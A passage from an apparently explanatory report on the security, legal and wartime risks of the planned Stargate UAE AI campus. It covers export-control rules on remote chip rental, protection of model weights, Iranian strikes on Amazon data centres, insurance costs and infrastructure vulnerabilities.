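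The Gulf's record is also too short to be very reassuring, because inspectors have had few chips to track so far. Humain received some Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in December 2025, according to Just Security. But Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow at the Institute for Progress, said in May 2026 that none of the chips promised to the UAE's G42 had arrived (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*).

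### Can Chinese companies rent the chips instead?

A Chinese developer can use chips it doesn't own by renting a cluster in another country, sending its data over the internet, training a model and downloading the result. The chips never move, so counting them won't detect this.

American export controls developed mainly to govern the movement of goods and technology, which made rentals of computing power harder to restrict. Licences partly addressed this, because the Bureau of Industry and Security could approve a shipment on condition that the buyer turned away certain customers. The bureau took a similar approach to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which let officials consider some sales there case by case, with conditions on customer checks and remote access.

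Critics writing in Just Security argued that the UAE's licence exemptions of July 2026 ended the limits on Chinese remote access there, because those limits existed only in the licences. American law did not generally stop the cloud companies on the approved list from renting computing to a Chinese customer. The requirement that every end user be on the list did not usually prevent such rentals, because a customer who rents a chip does not normally count as its end user.

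#### The November 2026 rule

Since 19 November, a different rule has restricted these rentals worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

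The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Its newer GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so it takes only around 200, or fewer than three racks.

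Two hundred chips is about 0.2% of the planned first phase of Stargate UAE. Chinese companies could run a modest service on that many, but they couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several of its own sites, because the limit applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share work over a network.

The rule also covers chips already installed. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

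For the UAE, this restores the main limit that critics said had disappeared in July. The requirement depends on how a data centre uses its chips, so G42 would need a licence to serve large Chinese customers even though it can import chips without one. It doesn't restore every condition a licence could include, such as regular reports or audits designed for a particular buyer. The new rule requires monthly reports for chips sent to American companies in the five countries with a high diversion risk, but the UAE isn't one of them.

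A Chinese customer could still try to get around the rule by renting through a company in Dubai or Singapore that hides its Chinese ownership. It could also rent just under 200 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though training one model across them would be slow. Operators have to investigate who owns their customers, but they earn money from the customers they accept. The rule is also less strict than a ban, because BIS can approve Chinese use on a case-by-case basis.

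Enforcement may be the larger weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen BIS issue a rule it hadn't written. The agency's unusual wording may mean it has doubts about a policy it must now enforce. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about past rentals are open to legal challenge. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

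Washington has threatened to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has only just gained its favoured status, so it would have a lot to lose. That gives Abu Dhabi a good reason to police G42's customers, if it believes Washington would carry out the threat.

### What does hosting a model expose?

A model can answer requests only if its weights are in the memory of the chips doing the work. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would therefore have to send a copy of the weights there. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes.

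Anyone who stole a copy of a model from a data centre could run it without paying for the research behind it or obeying the developer's restrictions, and could train it further to remove its safeguards. If the developer also trained models at the site, a thief might find unfinished models and training code there.

Hackers can attack a data centre in Abu Dhabi in much the same way as one in Texas. The difference is who has power over the building and its staff. If China tried to steal OpenAI's weights, G42 would have strong reasons to help stop it. But if the UAE government wanted the weights, OpenAI couldn't rely on G42's guards, because the country's national security adviser controls the company. There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to take an American developer's weights.

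Engineering can make model weights much harder to steal. The developer can encrypt the weights, keep the keys outside the country and use chips that decrypt the weights only in protected memory. It can also limit outgoing traffic. Suppose a rack serves 2,000 people at once and sends each of them 500 bytes of text a second, which is faster than most people read. The rack needs to send only one megabyte a second. If its traffic were capped at that rate, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which would give the operator time to notice the unusual transfer.

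None of this fully protects against a government with unlimited physical access to the machines, because its engineers could tamper with the hardware or look for flaws in the encryption. A developer's safest choice is to keep its most capable models elsewhere and run older or smaller ones in the Gulf, but that would make the campus less useful to customers who want the best model.

American export law now leaves much of this decision to developers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The US government never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule that tightened access to chips formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. The removal therefore matters less in practice than it might seem.

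#### Who checks G42?

G42's compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, commits the company to running its chips under American export requirements. In its public description of the system, G42 doesn't explain how it vets staff, who can enter the server halls or who holds a customer's encryption keys, all of which are important for protecting model weights.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the main outside authority over the system. Microsoft also has audit rights, but it isn't a neutral inspector because it owns shares in G42. G42 plans to use a monitoring system called the common operating picture. This could help American officials find a hidden Chinese customer, but its record of computing jobs wouldn't necessarily reveal an employee copying files.

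No independent auditor publishes findings on the security of these data centres, so OpenAI has to rely on its own staff and contracts, and everyone else on what G42, Microsoft and the two governments choose to disclose.

### Which data centres did Iran hit?

The first known strike on a data centre in the war came on 1 March 2026, a day after the fighting began. Objects hit an Amazon building in the UAE and started a fire, according to the company's first account, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department then shut off the power supply and the backup generators.

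The next day Amazon said drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the UAE and a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The outages affected banks and payment services, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

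| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on Amazon's service |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Drones hit two sites in the UAE and land near one in Bahrain | Two of three UAE zones fail; one Bahrain zone impaired |
| 1 April | Another strike in Bahrain | A second zone fails during April and the whole region goes offline |
| 30 April | Amazon expects repairs to take several more months | Billing remains suspended |
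| 21 July | Iran claims to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain infrastructure with cruise missiles | Region already offline |
| 15 September | Amazon gives up on recovering some data | Permanent losses in Bahrain and one UAE zone |

The April strike came a day after Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened American technology companies in the region, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Full recovery was still nearly half a year away at the end of April, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

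A ceasefire agreed on 17 June lasted about three weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that a cruise missile strike in July destroyed Amazon Web Services infrastructure in Bahrain, but Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not confirmed this when BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* appeared. Drecksler's *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) reports that Bloomberg later found damage at two Bahrain sites in satellite images, but the images didn't show how severe it was.

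By mid-September, parts of Amazon's cloud regions in Bahrain and the UAE had been down for more than six months. Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit UAE zone (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the outage there could last a year or more.

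#### Why the backups failed

Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The design depends on accidents rarely hitting several zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the March strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at the same time, so customers who had spread their systems across zones as recommended could still lose service.

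Customers with copies of their data in another country did much better. Amazon said most customers had restored their operations in other regions (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). MongoDB, a database company that runs on Amazon's cloud, urged users in the UAE region to move immediately and warned that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery option, in a notice titled *Impaired Cluster Operations*. Amazon also asked customers in the affected regions to keep moving their work elsewhere.

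These were general cloud sites, and no strike on the Abu Dhabi AI campus is publicly known. OpenAI could protect its weights and users' data just as cheaply by keeping copies abroad. Replacing the computing capacity would be much harder, because few data centres have tens of thousands of unused chips available. G42, as the likely owner of the $7.6 billion first phase, would bear most of the loss.

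### Insurance, construction and tenants

No insurance quote for the campus is public. The critics in Just Security calculated that the war would probably make a UAE data centre less profitable than an American one. They assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and war insurance costing 0.5% of the project's value each year. On those assumptions, the insurance would cost about $190 million a year and the extra construction $1.2 billion for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the project's cost.

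The delay could be more expensive than either. If the chips had already arrived and sat idle for all six months, they would lose useful life worth about $2.6 billion. G42 could avoid much of that by ordering them later. But before the war it took about 22 months to bring a 100 MW data centre online in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States, so a delay of about two months would remove the UAE's advantage in speed.

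An annual insurance rate of 0.5% also looks low after 2026. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, it would cover the total loss of a site only once every 200 years. In a single year, Amazon permanently lost customers' data across one whole region and in a third of another region's zones. Iran may have chosen Amazon's sites for particular reasons, and losing data isn't the same as losing a building. Even so, an insurer would probably want a much higher rate while the fighting continued.

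Construction has continued in Abu Dhabi, but the war has disrupted ports, delayed materials and made it harder to recruit specialists. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15% of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. Many of the others have homes or qualifications elsewhere and could leave if the attacks got worse.

The most important tenant, OpenAI, had also not signed a lease by September for the fifth of the 5 GW campus it was supposed to take, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Its November agreements to sell AI services to Abu Dhabi do not replace a lease. The war may not be the reason for the delay, since chip deliveries were also late. But without a lease, OpenAI can wait to see how safe the site is while G42 pays for the construction.

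### Cables, power and water

An attacker could also cut off a campus by damaging the undersea cables that connect it to the internet. Some of the Gulf's internet traffic travels through cables in the Strait of Hormuz, and much of its traffic with Europe passes through the Red Sea. Damage to Red Sea cables in September 2025 slowed connections across the Middle East, including connections to Microsoft's cloud. In wartime, repair ships may not be able to reach a break for months.

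A text chatbot needs little network capacity. A million people using it at once, at 500 bytes a second each, would need about 4 gigabits a second, and a single modern cable can carry thousands of times that. Abu Dhabi can also send traffic overland to the UAE's east coast, outside the Strait of Hormuz, so it could probably keep serving text as long as one good route survived. Longer routes would slow responses, and video would need far more capacity.

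Losing power is more serious, because the computers stop at once. If only the cooling fails, densely packed racks overheat within minutes. A strike on a large power station or main transmission line could affect the campus even if its buildings were undamaged. The UAE also imports some of its gas by pipeline from Qatar, which adds another point of failure. Batteries and on-site generators help, but backup power can fail in the kind of emergency it is meant for, as it did on 1 March when the fire department shut off the generators.

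The UAE gets most of its drinking water by removing salt from seawater, often at sites that also generate electricity, so one attack could reduce both supplies. A campus that cools its chips by evaporating water would be vulnerable to a water shortage. Circulating the same water in sealed pipes requires little new water but uses more electricity on hot days.

### Compared with sites in the United States

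American data centres face some of the same risks. US prosecutors have brought several cases over chips smuggled from the United States to China. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Texas. Hackers and dishonest employees threaten model weights in the United States too.

| Risk | At a US site | What the Gulf adds | What could reduce the added risk |
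|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Resale and smuggling | American inspectors need the host's cooperation | Rack counts and location checks |
| Chinese remote use | Rental inside the US appears to fall outside the November rule | American officials have less authority over non-American operators | Ownership checks and a credible threat of penalties |
| Theft of weights | Hackers and insiders | A host government with physical control | Foreign-held keys, traffic limits and older models |
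| Attack | Mostly sabotage and cyberattack | Missiles and drones | Stronger buildings, air defence and peace with Iran |
| Loss of power or connections | Storms and grid failures | War damage that crews can't safely repair | Several routes and on-site power |

Physical attacks can cause much longer outages than software faults. A software fault in Amazon's Virginia region in October 2025 disrupted services around the world, but engineers fixed it within a day. The outages in the Gulf have lasted for months because the buildings are damaged and in a war zone.

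Spending on protection can reduce much of the added risk. If stronger walls and better backup power added a fifth to the non-hardware cost of a gigawatt of capacity, the total cost would rise by only about 6%. Cooling equipment is harder to protect, because even underground halls must release their heat into the open air. Air defence can stop many drones and missiles, but the government decides which sites to defend first, and it will have to weigh data centres against homes, airports and water plants.

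Politics matters most for the risks of attack and of theft by the host government. Engineers can limit the damage from a missile and make model weights harder to steal, but they can't stop Iran from firing the missile or guarantee that a government in control of the site will never try to steal the weights.

Some measures that reduce one risk increase another. Spreading data centres across the UAE would make it harder for Iran to destroy them all, but BIS would have more sites to inspect and developers would have to protect their weights in more places. American operators make secret Chinese use less likely but make a site a more attractive target. The Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon because it supported the US military, according to Haranas. In March they also named Oracle, which is due to help run Stargate UAE, as a target, according to Drecksler. G42 can't easily reduce this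 risk by choosing tenants from other countries, because the campus is open only to American and other approved cloud providers.
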